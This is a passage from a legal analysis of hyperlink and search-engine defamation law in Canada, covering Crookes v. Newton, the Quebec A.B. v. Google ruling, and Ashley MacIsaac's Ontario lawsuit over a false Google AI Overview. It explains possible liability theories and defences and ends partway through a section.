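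The Supreme Court of Canada ended the case with its judgment in *Crookes v. Newton* on 19 October 2011. All nine judges ruled for Newton, as two lower courts had done, but they gave three sets of reasons. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for a majority of six. Bennett Jones' *Internet Links Excluded from Traditional Defamation Analysis* quotes her central holding that a hyperlink, by itself, "should never be seen as 'publication'" of the content it leads to.

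Abella compared a link to a footnote because both refer readers to something that exists elsewhere. A reader who follows a link leaves one source for another, and the person who added the link does not control what the other page contains. Abella also considered the consequences for the internet, which depends on links. Because defamation is a strict liability wrong, treating every link as publication would have exposed people to lawsuits over pages they had barely read, or that had changed since they linked to them. According to McGill University's *Are Hyperlinks Defamatory?*, critics had feared that a ruling for Crookes would have a chilling effect on internet use.

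The majority's protection covers only the link. Someone who repeats the defamatory content when presenting the link still publishes that content. If Newton had made the words "Crookes is a fraud" into a clickable link, he could not have relied on the footnote comparison. Abella also accepted that judges might later need to distinguish between different kinds of links.

Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish would have gone a little further and treated a link as publication if the surrounding text adopts or endorses the specific content it leads to. Under their test, a blogger who wrote "everything in this article is true" above a link could be liable without repeating any of the article's allegations.

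Justice Marie Deschamps rejected a general exemption for links. She would have found publication where someone deliberately makes defamatory information readily available to another person in a form they can understand. Under her approach, linking directly to a defamatory article is riskier than linking to a website's front page. The plaintiff would also need to show that the information reached someone. Blaney McMurtry (2011) noted that the court had no evidence that anyone had used Newton's links to read the statements.

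The majority's rule was very useful to search engines. If a blogger who chooses each link by hand isn't a publisher, a company whose software lists pages automatically has an even better argument that it isn't one. WILMAP's *Supreme Court of Canada, Crookes v. Newton, 2011 SCC 47*, a summary from Stanford University, explains that the majority required "knowing involvement" in publishing the words and considered linking too passive to qualify. Google later cited *Niemela v. Malamas*, a 2015 British Columbia trial court decision, as an example of a court applying *Crookes* to its search results.

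However, the title or excerpt in an ordinary search result might repeat the defamatory words. The safest result under *Crookes* is therefore a web address with no title or excerpt. Google took this approach for a Quebec businessman whom a website had falsely accused of being a convicted child molester.

### The post about A.B.

The Quebec Court of Appeal's decision in *A.B. c. Google* (2026), usually called *A.B. v. Google* in English, describes what happened to the businessman, whom the courts call A.B. to protect his identity. He worked in real estate, moved to New York in 1993 and returned to Quebec in 2010.

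On 5 April 2006, a former employee who was disputing his dismissal from A.B.'s brokerage posted a complaint on the website Ripoff Report. He called A.B. a con artist and wrote that A.B. had been "convicted of child molestation in 1984". A.B. had no criminal convictions. He found the post in April 2007 when he searched for his own name, and a friend asked both the website and Google to remove it. Google refused, citing section 230 of the United States Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

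A New York lawyer told A.B. that November that he could not sue anyone. Section 230 protected Google, and New York's one-year limit for suing the author for defamation had expired in the same month that A.B. found the post.

He had more success with Google in Canada. On 30 April 2009, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police certified that he had no convictions. Eight days later, Google told him that it had removed the link to the post from its Canadian search results. The link came back in 2009 and again in 2011, and each time Google removed it at his request.

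In December 2015, A.B.'s lawyers reported that it had reappeared. This time Google agreed to remove the title, the excerpt and its stored copy of the page, but not the link. Google explained that its policy followed each country's law and that, under *Crookes*, a link was not defamatory unless it repeated the defamatory content. The bare link was hard to find because a user had to search for A.B.'s name together with certain other words, but anyone who suspected him of such a crime might search for those words.

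A.B. sued in March 2016 and eventually asked for $1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. On 28 March 2023, Justice Azimuddin Hussain of the Quebec Superior Court awarded him $500,000 for moral injury, which is harm other than financial loss. Both sides appealed. The appeal court heard the appeals in October 2024 and ruled on 11 February 2026. Justice Benoît Moore wrote the reasons, and two other judges agreed.

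| Issue | Trial judge, 2023 | Appeal court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Punitive damages | None | $1.5 million |
| De-indexing pages with his name on two complaint sites | Yes, for users in Quebec | Unchanged |
| De-indexing any page with his name near words such as "child molester" | No | No |
| Permanent ban on naming him | No | No, but the temporary ban continues during any Supreme Court proceedings |

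### Why Crookes did not protect Google in Quebec

Google argued that a bare link is only a string of characters and conveys nothing about anyone. It also warned that if giving access to defamatory content were wrongful, a library or bookshop could be liable for what is on its shelves.

Moore's main answer was that *Crookes* concerned a different legal system. At common law, a defamation plaintiff has to prove publication, among other elements, and Abella's rule determines when a link counts as publication. Quebec's civil law has no separate list of elements for defamation. The plaintiff relies on article 1457 of the Civil Code, which requires people who cause injury through their own fault to make up for the injury. Fault means behaving differently from a reasonable person in the same circumstances. To decide whether there was fault, a judge has to consider everything the defendant knew and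 did, so a rule that links are never publication cannot decide the case.

Moore also distinguished the case from Newton's on its facts. Newton was an author who added links to his own article, while Google was an intermediary, a service that carries or points to other people's content without writing it. Google also kept showing a link after learning that the linked page was false. The Quebec and American statutes that mattered in the case both treat intermediaries differently from authors.

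This second distinction is the one that could matter outside Quebec, but it is also easier to attack. Abella reasoned that a person who adds a link does not control the linked page. That is as true of Google as it was of Newton, even after Google learns that the page is false. Its knowledge does make the comparison with a footnote less convincing, because a careful author who learned that a footnote led readers to a false accusation would probably remove it. Moore accepted that free expression and the development of the internet matter in Quebec too, and he noted that trial judges there had reached the same result as *Crookes* in cases about authors who linked. He said only that the answer for a search engine at common law was "not at all obvious", without saying that a court would have to find against it.

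### What section 22 requires after notice

Google's liability came from section 22 of Quebec's 2001 Act to establish a legal framework for information technology. Under that section, a service that offers an index, links or search tools is generally not responsible for what others do with them, and under section 27 it does not have to monitor content or look for wrongdoing. But the service "may incur responsibility" if it becomes aware that someone is using it for an illicit activity and does not promptly stop serving that person.

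Moore read this as a duty to act after notice. The service must have a reasonable degree of certainty before the duty applies, so a complaint alone is not enough. Google can ask for proof, and in some cases it can wait for a court to rule that the content is defamatory. For example, a restaurant owner who calls a bad review dishonest would probably have to get a judgment first. A.B.'s case was much simpler because it depended on whether he had a conviction, and Google had known since the police certificate of 2009 that he did not.

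Google argued that reading a defamatory post is not against the law, so its search engine was not assisting an illicit activity. Moore replied that "illicit" is broader than "illegal", and that posting a defamatory accusation is a civil wrong even if reading it is not. The appropriate response was to remove the link. A service can still defend itself by showing that it was diligent or that technical limits prevented it from complying, for instance because a link keeps coming back. Google could not use that defence because it had already removed this link several times.

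Google's remaining defence was its good-faith belief that *Crookes* allowed it to keep the link. Moore was unimpressed, partly because Google had refused to disclose the internal policy it claimed to be following. He added that a sincere but mistaken reading of the law does not excuse breaking it.

At trial, Google had also relied on a trade treaty, the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement. Article 19.17 bars the three countries from treating an online service as the creator of information when deciding whether the service is liable for harm, except to the extent that it helped create or develop that information. Google argued that the judge therefore had to interpret Quebec law as giving it protection as broad as section 230. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer who has written about both rulings, reports that the trial judge rejected this argument. Moore's reasons do not mention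 the agreement. He discussed section 230 as evidence that the United States had chosen a different balance from Quebec's.

### Sookman's criticism

Sookman mainly objects that the court treated a provision meant to protect intermediaries as a source of liability. Section 22 begins with the rule that intermediaries are not responsible, which is how lawmakers normally write a safe harbour, a rule that protects a service as long as it meets certain conditions. A service that breaks the conditions loses the protection, but the plaintiff must still show that some other law makes it liable. On this reading, A.B. would have had to show that keeping a bare link was a fault under article 1457, and Google could have used the reasoning in *Crookes* to argue that it was not.

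The statute's wording gives Sookman considerable support. The phrase "may incur responsibility" leaves liability open, while other sections are much more direct. Section 62 makes certain people "liable for any damage" caused by inaccurate electronic certificates, and several others state what someone "must" do. Sookman also points to similar safe harbours in the European Union's 2000 e-commerce directive and in American and Canadian copyright law, which limit liability without creating any.

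The best answer to him is article 1457 of the Civil Code, which he quotes against the court. It requires everyone to follow the rules of conduct that apply to them "according to the circumstances, usage or law". A statute can therefore set the standard of behaviour, and the Code makes anyone who falls below it liable. If section 22 describes what a reasonable search engine does once it knows that a page is defamatory, it does not need its own rule on damages. The defences of diligence and technical difficulty also mean that a search engine isn't automatically liable when a link stays up.

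Sookman suggests that the legislative debates might have shown that lawmakers only wanted to protect passive intermediaries. Moore did cite them. In May 2001, the responsible minister told a committee that a provider is responsible to the extent that it becomes aware that documents it keeps are illicit, and gave damage to reputation as an example. This supports the court's interpretation, but the minister was talking about services that store documents, and a brief remark in committee cannot settle how a different paragraph applies to search engines.

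Sookman has the better argument about how safe harbours usually work, but the court's reading fits Quebec's general law of fault better than he acknowledges. A.B. might also have won under Sookman's reading. The trial judge had found that, even without section 22, Google committed a fault under article 1457 by refusing to remove a link to a post it knew was defamatory. Moore decided he did not need to rule on that point. If the Supreme Court rejected his interpretation of section 22, it could still uphold Google's liability on the trial judge's other ground.

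Sookman's point about the trade agreement is harder to assess. He argues that Moore should have determined whether Google was creating content or acting as a passive intermediary, since article 19.17 depends on that difference. But the court in A.B. did not need to treat Google as the author of the post. It held Google responsible for its own refusal to act after notice, which is arguably a different basis for liability. A treaty also does not by itself override a Canadian statute, although judges may use one to interpret unclear wording.

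### From $500,000 to $25,000, and then $1.5 million

The appeal court cut the compensation by 95% because Google had not written the post and, on the trial judge's own findings, had done nothing wrong before 2015. Moore concluded that the trial judge had nevertheless compensated A.B. for some of his earlier suffering. The trial judge had also worked backwards from A.B.'s valuation of his injury, which encourages plaintiffs to ask for too much, and had gone well above the awards in most similar cases with little explanation.

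There was also no evidence that anyone had reached the post through Google since 2015. Google argued that A.B. had therefore suffered no injury. Moore disagreed, because he was compensating A.B. for a psychological injury, and experts had confirmed that knowing the link could appear at any time affected A.B. But the lack of any known reader reduced the amount he awarded. MacIsaac had a stronger case on this point, because a community's leaders had cancelled his concert over what Google displayed.

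Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, a provincial statute, allows punitive damages for an "unlawful and intentional" interference with a person's rights. The trial judge had refused them because Google believed that it was obeying the law. Moore held that this was the wrong test, because a defendant does not have to intend to break the law. It is enough that the defendant wants to cause the harm or knows that the harm is at least extremely probable. A.B. and his friend had been telling Google about the harm since 2007, and Google continued to refuse during the lawsuit, even after its own expert had confirmed that the post was affecting A.B.'s psychological health.

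Google was also free to remove the link. One of its employees testified that the company voluntarily removes links to content a court has declared defamatory, even if the court's order is not addressed to Google. Moore called Google's persistence stubbornness and treated it as an aggravating factor.

Moore found it difficult to choose an amount that would matter to Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned more than $16 billion in net income in a single quarter of 2022, or $1.5 million roughly every ten minutes. He therefore gave more weight to denouncing the conduct and deterring other companies than to the effect on Google's finances.

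MacIsaac coincidentally claimed the same amount from Google in the same month. A.B.'s $1.5 million was for punitive damages alone, under a Quebec statute, while MacIsaac sought that sum as the total of his general, aggravated and punitive damages. No court ever assessed the amount he claimed.

### An order that stops at Quebec's borders

The de-indexing order requires Google to stop showing users in Quebec any page from Ripoff Report or a similar site, US Complaints, that contains A.B.'s name. Google objected that this could hide lawful pages and wanted the order to list specific addresses. Moore upheld the broader wording because the post's address had changed several times and because searches for A.B.'s name on those sites had turned up only that post.

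A.B. also wanted Google to remove every page where his name appeared within 15 words of terms such as "pederast". This would have hidden news reports that he had won and that the accusation was false. Moore refused because such an order could remove lawful content and restrict access to reporting about the courts.

A.B. also asked for a worldwide order, relying on *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.*, a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its results everywhere. The company whose websites were removed had been selling products based on stolen trade secrets. Moore pointed out that most countries prohibit such sales, but countries disagree about how to balance reputation against free speech. The *Equustek* order was also temporary and easier to change. Since 2017, Google has automatically sent people searching in Canada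 to its Canadian service, so an order no longer has to apply worldwide to work within the country.

Google warned that if Canadian courts could remove speech worldwide, courts in undemocratic countries could demand the same. Moore regarded this as a real danger. But the result is unsatisfying for A.B., who spent much of his career in New York, where former colleagues can still find the link. A worldwide order might not have solved this. Lenczner Slaght's *A Crack in Crookes?* (2026) notes that an American court declined to enforce the worldwide order in *Equustek*.

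### What an Ontario judge could take from the ruling

*A.B. v. Google* does not bind Ontario courts, which must follow the Ontario Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court of Canada but not another province's appeal court. The ruling also rests on a Quebec statute and the civil law of fault, neither of which governs a defamation claim in Ontario. *Crookes* is a Supreme Court decision on the common law, so Ontario judges must follow it wherever it applies.

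They may still find Moore's reasoning persuasive. Lenczner Slaght, a Canadian law firm, expects plaintiffs outside Quebec to argue that an intermediary should be liable if it knows content is clearly defamatory and fails to act, even without a court order. The common law already has a related defence, innocent dissemination, which a distributor loses once it knows of the libel.

However, a rule that makes search engines liable once they are notified of a false statement would have done little for MacIsaac. No report shows that anyone had warned Google about the summary before Sipekne'katik cancelled the concert, and the false statements disappeared within days of his public complaint. Such a rule helps someone like A.B., who can prove that an accusation is false and has to ask repeatedly for its removal, much more than someone who first learns of a false statement when he loses work because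 of it.

MacIsaac's complaint was also about words that Google's own software had written. A.B. could identify the lie's author, a former employee, even if it was too late to sue him, and Google could remove the link without affecting the post. In MacIsaac's case, the false statement first appeared in the summary, as far as anyone has shown, and readers could see it without leaving Google's page. These differences undermine the comparison with a footnote, though no Canadian court had decided whether *Crookes* would cover an AI Overview.

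The Supreme Court of Canada may yet revise the law on links, but it hears most civil cases only if it first grants permission, known as leave. According to the docket for *A.B. v. Google LLC* (2026), file 42289, A.B. applied for leave on 10 April 2026, and Google asked on 14 May for leave to cross-appeal. The court posts the parties' written arguments online only if it grants leave, but A.B. presumably wants more compensation or a broader order, and Google presumably disputes its liability.

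If the court refuses leave, the Quebec judgment stands, but a refusal does not mean the judges agree with Moore's reasoning. If it grants leave, it could explain how far *Crookes* protects search engines that know a page is false, including in common-law cases. Google filed the last written reply on 22 June, and as of 24 October 2026 the docket showed no decision on either application.

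## February to May 2026: what the lawsuit claimed

In February 2026, the month of the Quebec ruling, MacIsaac filed his statement of claim in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, the province's main trial court. He sued Google LLC, the American company that A.B. had also sued. The press did not report the lawsuit until 4 May.

MacIsaac had said in December that he would need a lawyer willing to work for free, and offers came quickly. According to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), he told CBC News that several Canadian firms had offered to represent him without charge, and he later told the National Post he had heard from lawyers around the world. He chose the first to contact him, Gabriel Latner of the Toronto firm Advocan LLP, partly because Latner had mentioned being married to a Cape Bretoner. It is unclear whether Latner was acting for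 free.

The statement of claim is probably the best surviving record of what the summary said, because a plaintiff who sues for defamation in Ontario normally has to set out the words he objects to. Reporters quoted only short passages from the claim. The National Post and The Canadian Press quoted the most, in stories of 4 May, but neither gave a court file number, which would make it easier to order a copy.

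### Google as the publisher

MacIsaac's main allegation was that Google itself had published the false statements. In his claim, he called Google the "creator and operator" of the AI Overview. He told The Canadian Press that this was "not a search engine just scanning through things" and passing on somebody else's story.

The allegation was meant to keep *Crookes* from applying to the case. If a judge accepted it, strict liability would also mean that MacIsaac did not have to explain how the software had confused two men.

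He also alleged that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" that led to the cancellation. A defamatory statement is republished when someone who received it repeats it to others. For example, if a newspaper falsely reports that a builder cheats his customers, a reader might warn her neighbour, who then cancels a contract with him. Even though the neighbour never saw the report, the builder can argue that the newspaper should pay for the lost contract because it could have expected readers to pass on the warning.

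The National Post describes complaints from Sipekne'katik community members who had seen the summary, while The Canadian Press writes that the First Nation confronted MacIsaac with it. The chief and council may have looked him up on Google themselves, in which case Google's software gave them the false statements directly, or they may have relied on what members told or showed them. In the second case, MacIsaac needed the republication allegation to connect Google to the lost concert. Including it allowed him to sue without knowing which had happened.

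### Defective design

MacIsaac also sought damages by alleging that Google was liable for the AI Overview's "defective design". The term comes from product liability, the law on harm caused by faulty products. A cracked rung on one ladder is a manufacturing defect, but if every ladder of that model tips over when someone stands near the top, the design is defective, even though the factory built each one to plan. MacIsaac was in effect arguing that the AI Overview had a design defect because it could accuse an innocent man of a crime while working as Google had built it.

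According to the National Post, MacIsaac alleged that Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect people when its system returned false information. The published passages do not specify which steps Google should have taken. He told The Canadian Press only that the "guardrails were not there".

The Canadian Press reported that MacIsaac also alleged Google "knew, or ought to have known" about the product's flaws, including the risk of false answers. The phrase means that Google was aware of the flaws or that a reasonable company in its position would have been. Google's own published warnings would have made actual awareness easy to prove.

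But this general knowledge about the product is very different from knowing that a particular summary was accusing MacIsaac. Neither news report describes an allegation that Google knew about the false summary before the First Nation acted on it. The Fader mentions a Guardian investigation, published around the start of January 2026, which found that Google's AI had given users misleading health advice. The investigation came too late to warn Google before the concert, though it might have led MacIsaac's lawyer to earlier complaints.

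Google's warnings could also have helped its defence, since a warning is one of the steps a company can take to make a product safer. MacIsaac, however, told the National Post that people do not notice "small disclaimers" when they type in a name and see the false statements. That is plausible. A warning also reaches only the person reading the summary, while the summary may harm someone else, who has no chance to heed the warning.

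The design allegation gave MacIsaac a fallback if a judge decided that Google had not published the summary. But by relying on it he would have lost much of the advantage of suing for defamation, because he would probably have had to prove that Google had been careless.

### No apology and no retraction

MacIsaac also alleged that, after the mistake became public, Google had not contacted him or apologised, and had not accepted responsibility for the statements "or even that they were untrue". Google's only known response was the general statement it had given reporters in December.

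MacIsaac claimed that Google had not made a "full and fair retraction", a phrase from Ontario's Libel and Slander Act. The Act lets newspapers and broadcasters limit the damages they owe in some cases by promptly publishing such a retraction. Whether or not this provision could apply to a search engine, removing a false statement is different from correcting it. Once the summary was gone, new readers could not see it, but people who had already read it did not learn that it was wrong. A newspaper can print a correction where many of the same readers will find it. Google could have put one on the results page for MacIsaac's name, but people who had already looked him up might never have searched for him again.

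Companies often avoid apologising because they fear a court will treat an apology as an admission of liability. Ontario's Apology Act of 2009 largely removes that concern by preventing apologies from counting as admissions in civil cases. Google may have had other reasons for saying little, such as the number of other people who might ask for an apology, but it has not given any.

### C$1.5 million in three equal parts

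The total consisted of C$500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages, according to Tech Newsday. Particle gives the amounts in Canadian dollars ("CA$"), but most Canadian reports use a plain dollar sign, which readers elsewhere could mistake for US dollars.

The National Post gives the total as "at least" $1.5 million, while The Canadian Press gives it as $1.5 million, possibly because MacIsaac also wanted compensation for specific financial losses, such as the fee for the cancelled concert. A plaintiff can claim such losses separately once he has calculated them. Neither report mentions a separate sum for that fee.

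A third of the C$1.5 million MacIsaac claimed was for the harm itself. He sought the other C$1 million as aggravated damages, punitive damages or both because, he alleged, Google had given a "cavalier and indifferent response" to such serious accusations, some of them involving children.

To support his claim for punitive damages, MacIsaac argued that a court would have reason to award substantial ones if a human spokesperson for Google had announced that he was a sex offender. He argued that Google had created and controlled the software, so it "should not have lesser liability" just because a program had made the accusation.

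The comparison to a spokesperson is a good argument about responsibility. A company chooses its spokespeople, tells them what they may discuss and benefits from what they say. Google likewise decides which searches produce a summary and displays those summaries on its own page. If a company could avoid liability by replacing a spokesperson with a program, it would have a reason to automate the statements most likely to get it sued.

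The comparison with a spokesperson works less well as an argument for punishment. A spokesperson who accuses a musician of sexual assault may know that the accusation is false, or may not care, and that is a large part of why the accusation deserves punishment. The case for punitive damages would be much weaker against an honest spokesperson who had misread a court report, and the software's mistake seems closer to that. MacIsaac therefore needed evidence about people at Google, either those who released the product knowing its faults or those who decided how to respond to him. His complaint about a "cavalier" response concerns those who decided how to respond, but the false statements were gone within days of his public post, whereas Google had refused A.B. for years.

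### MacIsaac's reasons for suing

MacIsaac told the National Post that he was used to reporters "taking an angle" on him after years of coverage of his politics, sexuality, cannabis use and behaviour on stage. He said this accusation was different because it came from one of the largest companies in the world, and that suing seemed "the only way forward". He told The Canadian Press that he did not know how long the label would follow him.

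He also wanted to protect people without his public profile. The bigger question for him was whether Google had prevented the same thing from happening to "Joe Smith or whoever else". MacIsaac's complaint became national news within days, and lawyers came to him, but a plumber who loses a job because of a false summary may never learn why, and newspapers are unlikely to publish a correction for him.

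MacIsaac said that he uses AI himself and that its drawbacks should not outweigh its benefits, but he wanted guardrails against mistakes like the one about him. This position fits the design allegation, since Google could in principle have kept the product and made it safer.

The lawsuit was not an ideal way to get those guardrails, because the main remedy MacIsaac is known to have sought was money. None of the published passages mentions a request that the court order Google to change how it writes about people. A large award, or a ruling that other plaintiffs could use, could still have pushed Google to make that change. After speaking to The Canadian Press on 4 May, MacIsaac said he did not intend to give more interviews about the case.

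### What Google showed in May 2026

The National Post found that, by the time the press reported the lawsuit, AI Overviews were appearing again in searches that included MacIsaac's name and now mentioned the earlier errors. People who searched for the other man's offences saw a warning about the mix-up.

This was better for MacIsaac than the false accusation, and it partly served as a retraction. But people looking up the fiddler would also read about sex offences he had not committed. A hurried reader might remember the offences and forget the correction. MacIsaac could do little about this, because the correction had become part of the news about him.

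The new summaries are also weak evidence that Google had fixed the underlying problem. In December, the web probably contained biographies of the musician and court reports about the other man, but nothing saying that they were different people. By May, dozens of news stories had explained the mistake. A language model can repeat the explanation from those stories without having become any better at telling two people apart, and it would have no such stories to retrieve about Joe Smith.

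### Google's missing response

Google had not filed a response to the claim by May, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. Neither the company nor its Canadian lawyers answered the National Post's questions, and The Canadian Press could not reach a spokesperson.

Google had not responded, but its deadline to do so may not have passed. Ontario's rules give a plaintiff six months to deliver a claim to the defendant after the court issues it. A defendant who receives it in the United States then normally has 40 days to file a defence, and lawyers often agree to extend the deadline. It is not known whether or when MacIsaac formally served the claim on Google. If the deadline had passed, he could have asked the court to treat Google as in default, which can lead to a judgment without a full trial, but there is no report that he did.

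Google probably never filed a defence. Ridder's August report for The Canadian Press on the end of the case does not mention one, and neither do the reports from May, though short news stories could easily have left it out. If there was no defence, Google never had to take a position in this case on whether it was the publisher of the summary.

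## How an Ontario court might have tested the claims

MacIsaac ended his lawsuit before a judge ruled on any of it, so it is uncertain which of his claims would have succeeded. Earlier decisions allow some predictions, but none of those decisions concerned an AI Overview. Google never set out its side, so its likely arguments have to be inferred from what defendants have argued in similar cases.

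### Obstacles before trial

Google could first have argued that the case did not belong in Ontario, because the concert and the people known to have acted on the summary were in Nova Scotia. Under Canadian law, defamation happens wherever someone reads the words. MacIsaac lived in Windsor and had a reputation to protect in Ontario, but he needed evidence that someone else in the province had read the summary. The Globe and Mail's test search might have been enough, if the person who ran it was in Ontario. Google could also have asked the judge to send the case to Nova Scotia as the more convenient place, but it would have gained little, because courts there apply the same common law.

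The deadlines in Ontario's Libel and Slander Act were a more serious risk. Anyone suing over a libel in a newspaper or broadcast must give the defendant written notice within six weeks of learning of it, and must sue within three months. MacIsaac apparently learned of the summary in the week of 15 December, so any notice was due in the last week of January. He sued in February, within the three months, but no report says whether he sent a notice.

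The Act's definition of broadcasting includes writing sent to the public by cable or fibre-optic line, which could describe much of the internet. *Libel via Language Models* (Wills, 2024) compares how Canadian and English libel law might apply to language models. The closest Ontario case it cites, from 2022, does not analyse whether the definition covers internet intermediaries. But the Act's deadlines apply only to newspapers printed and published in Ontario and to broadcasts from a station in Ontario. An American company's search engine is hard to describe as either, so MacIsaac had the better argument.

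Google might also have sought early dismissal through an anti-SLAPP motion, which Ontario created to stop people using lawsuits to silence public debate. If the speech concerns a matter of public interest, the plaintiff has to show that his claim has substantial merit, that there is reason to think the defendant has no valid defence, and that the harm outweighs the value of protecting the speech. Google could reasonably have argued that the public has an interest in knowing whether a performer is a sex offender, but a false answer does not serve that interest. Lenczner Slaght's *2025 Snapshot Defamation* (2026) lists four cases in which courts awarded the winning side more than $100,000 in costs.

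### Author or intermediary

To show that Google published the accusation, MacIsaac could have cited *Crookes et al. v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada decision Google was most likely to rely on. The majority reasoned that when someone follows a link to a libel, the publisher is the person who created or posted the defamatory words. By that reasoning, Google was the publisher, because its software had apparently created the accusation.

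Howard Winkler, a Canadian media and defamation lawyer with more than 40 years' experience who was not involved in the case, thought MacIsaac should win this point. He told the National Post that an AI Overview reviews what is on the internet and publishes its own summary, so he found it "hard to imagine" how Google could avoid being the publisher. He did not base this on *A.B. v. Google*, which he thought might have little influence outside Quebec. Winkler hoped the case would reach trial and said Google should have to compensate people harmed by its AI as "a cost of doing business".

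Three Bennett Jones lawyers, Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), were more cautious, writing in *When AI Speaks for Itself* that a court "may" treat a company as the publisher of what its AI writes if the company designs and controls the safeguards and objectives that shape it. They relied on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. That ruling helps MacIsaac because it rejects the idea that a company can blame its software as if it were a separate party. But it came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a customer who had relied on bad advice, so it would have carried little weight with an Ontario judge deciding a libel case.

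Google's best defence would have been that nobody at the company knew what the summary said. *Crookes* required knowing involvement in publishing the words, as WILMAP notes. A program had produced the summary in response to a stranger's search. Judges had already accepted a similar argument about snippets, the short extracts beneath the links in ordinary search results, and Google could have described an AI Overview as a longer snippet. In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), an English judge decided that Google had not published a defamatory snippet, because software had assembled it without human input. A British Columbia judge reached a similar result in *Niemela v. Malamas* (2015).

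An Australian judge took a different view in *Trkulja v. Google* (2012), after Google's image search had shown a Melbourne man among pictures of people linked to organised crime. The judge held that a jury could find Google intended to publish whatever its automated systems produced, because people had designed the systems to produce it. The jury had awarded the man A$200,000.

The Australian reasoning fits an AI Overview better. A snippet copies someone else's words, and the injured person can usually sue that author. The false statement about MacIsaac apparently had no other author, so if Google did not count as its publisher, he would have had nobody to sue for it. It should also not matter that no employee typed the words. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that common-law defamation liability has never required the defendant to have written or spoken the words herself.

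Wills argues that language models undermine common-sense assumptions built into libel law, so minor differences between old decisions could have significant consequences. One such assumption may be that whoever composes a sentence knows what it says. The majority in *Crookes* remarked that the traditional rule on publication might deserve more scrutiny in future, and a judge could have relied on that remark to require that a defendant know the words it publishes.

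Such a requirement would reward a company for not checking what its software writes, so there is good reason to expect judges to resist it. MacIsaac had a much stronger case than Google on publication. By the time he withdrew, a Munich court had ruled against Google over false AI Overviews (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), though Ontario judges do not have to follow German decisions.

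### Defences for an honest mistake

If Google was the publisher, it could still have tried the defence of innocent dissemination. No one is known to have warned it about the summary before Sipekne'katik cancelled the concert, and its staff cannot read every summary in advance. It is uncertain how this defence applies to internet companies after *Crookes*. Under the doctrine of secondary publication, a distributor counts as a publisher but can escape liability by proving that it was innocent. Wills quotes two Canadian law professors, Emily Laidlaw and Hilary Young, who wrote in 2018 that it was "too soon" to declare this doctrine dead in Canada.

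The defence of innocent dissemination would probably have failed. It can protect a bookseller because someone else wrote the book, but Google's own program generated the summary. Google would also have had to prove that it was not negligent, even though it had acknowledged in March 2025 that its AI Overviews could misinterpret web pages.

Qualified privilege looks more promising for Google. It can protect someone who gives an honest answer to a person with a legitimate interest in it. Wills cites this rule in his analysis of language models. People at Sipekne'katik had good reason to want to know whether a performer at a community event was a sex offender. MacIsaac could have defeated the privilege by proving malice, but it is hard to see how software could be malicious.

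However, Google answers anyone who searches, whatever their reason, and does so as a business. In *Macintosh v. Dun* (1908), the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, refused privilege to a company that sold reports on traders' credit. The judges thought a business trading in information about other people should bear the risk of getting it wrong. That reasoning applies well to a search engine, so MacIsaac probably had the better argument. Still, privilege was the defence he had most reason to worry about.

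Responsible communication would have been much harder for Google to prove, because nothing suggests that its software made any effort to verify the accusation.

### Whether a warning changes the meaning

A court interprets words as a reasonable reader would, considering the whole publication. Google could therefore have relied on its notice that "AI responses may include mistakes" and on the links beside the text, arguing that a sensible reader would check anything serious before believing it.

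An American court had accepted a related argument in May 2025, when it dismissed a claim against OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains that the user who received the answer knew the program might invent things, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists the significance of disclaimers among the important questions the ruling raises. The ruling would have been a weak precedent in Ontario because it depended partly on what one unusually well-informed user knew.

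MacIsaac could have replied that a general warning does not contradict a specific accusation. A note saying the convictions belonged to a different man would have removed the damaging impression, but "may include mistakes" leaves the reader thinking MacIsaac was probably convicted. A newspaper could not avoid liability by printing on every front page that some of its stories might be wrong. The American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy takes the same position on AI companies' warnings under American law.

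Canadian judges have also been reluctant to assume that people discount what they read online. Lenczner Slaght reports that the Law Commission of Ontario and some litigants have suggested that courts make this assumption for certain social media posts, but that the courts have not accepted this. MacIsaac had the much stronger argument, because it would be odd to make this assumption for a search engine, which people use to find facts.

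When a court decides what words ordinarily mean, it generally does not hear evidence of how particular readers understood them. MacIsaac therefore could not have relied only on the fact that the chief and council believed the summary. The cancellation would have mattered mainly as evidence of harm.

Showing that the convictions were real but belonged to somebody else would not have helped Google either. In an English case, a newspaper had accurately reported that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had been convicted of bigamy. Another Harold Newstead, a Camberwell hairdresser of about the same age, sued. In 1940, the Court of Appeal refused to dismiss his claim, even though the newspaper had not meant him. The jury valued the harm to him at one farthing, a quarter of a penny. MacIsaac had a better case than the hairdresser because the summary placed the convictions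 in his own biography.

### Proving text that changes between searches

MacIsaac also had to prove what the summary said and that someone else had read it. Reports of the registry term conflict, which suggests that this could have been difficult. Google could have argued that the community had read a different summary from the one he was suing over.

MacIsaac's best evidence would have been screenshots from the people who complained, followed by their testimony. He could also have demanded any relevant records Google had kept, because each side in an Ontario lawsuit must disclose the relevant documents it holds.

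The summary's changing text would not by itself have stopped MacIsaac from proving publication. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* responds to the argument that an AI's answers are private exchanges whose wording can differ for each user by saying that defamation law has always covered writings addressed to one person, such as letters. On that reasoning, every version of the summary was a separate publication to whoever read it, and MacIsaac needed to prove only one. If two witnesses disagreed about how long the summary said he was on the registry, but both remembered reading that he had been convicted of luring a child, a judge could still find that Google had displayed that accusation.

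Google's objection would have had more effect on the amount of damages. Without Google's records, MacIsaac could not have shown how many people had read any version.

### From a phone screen to the band council

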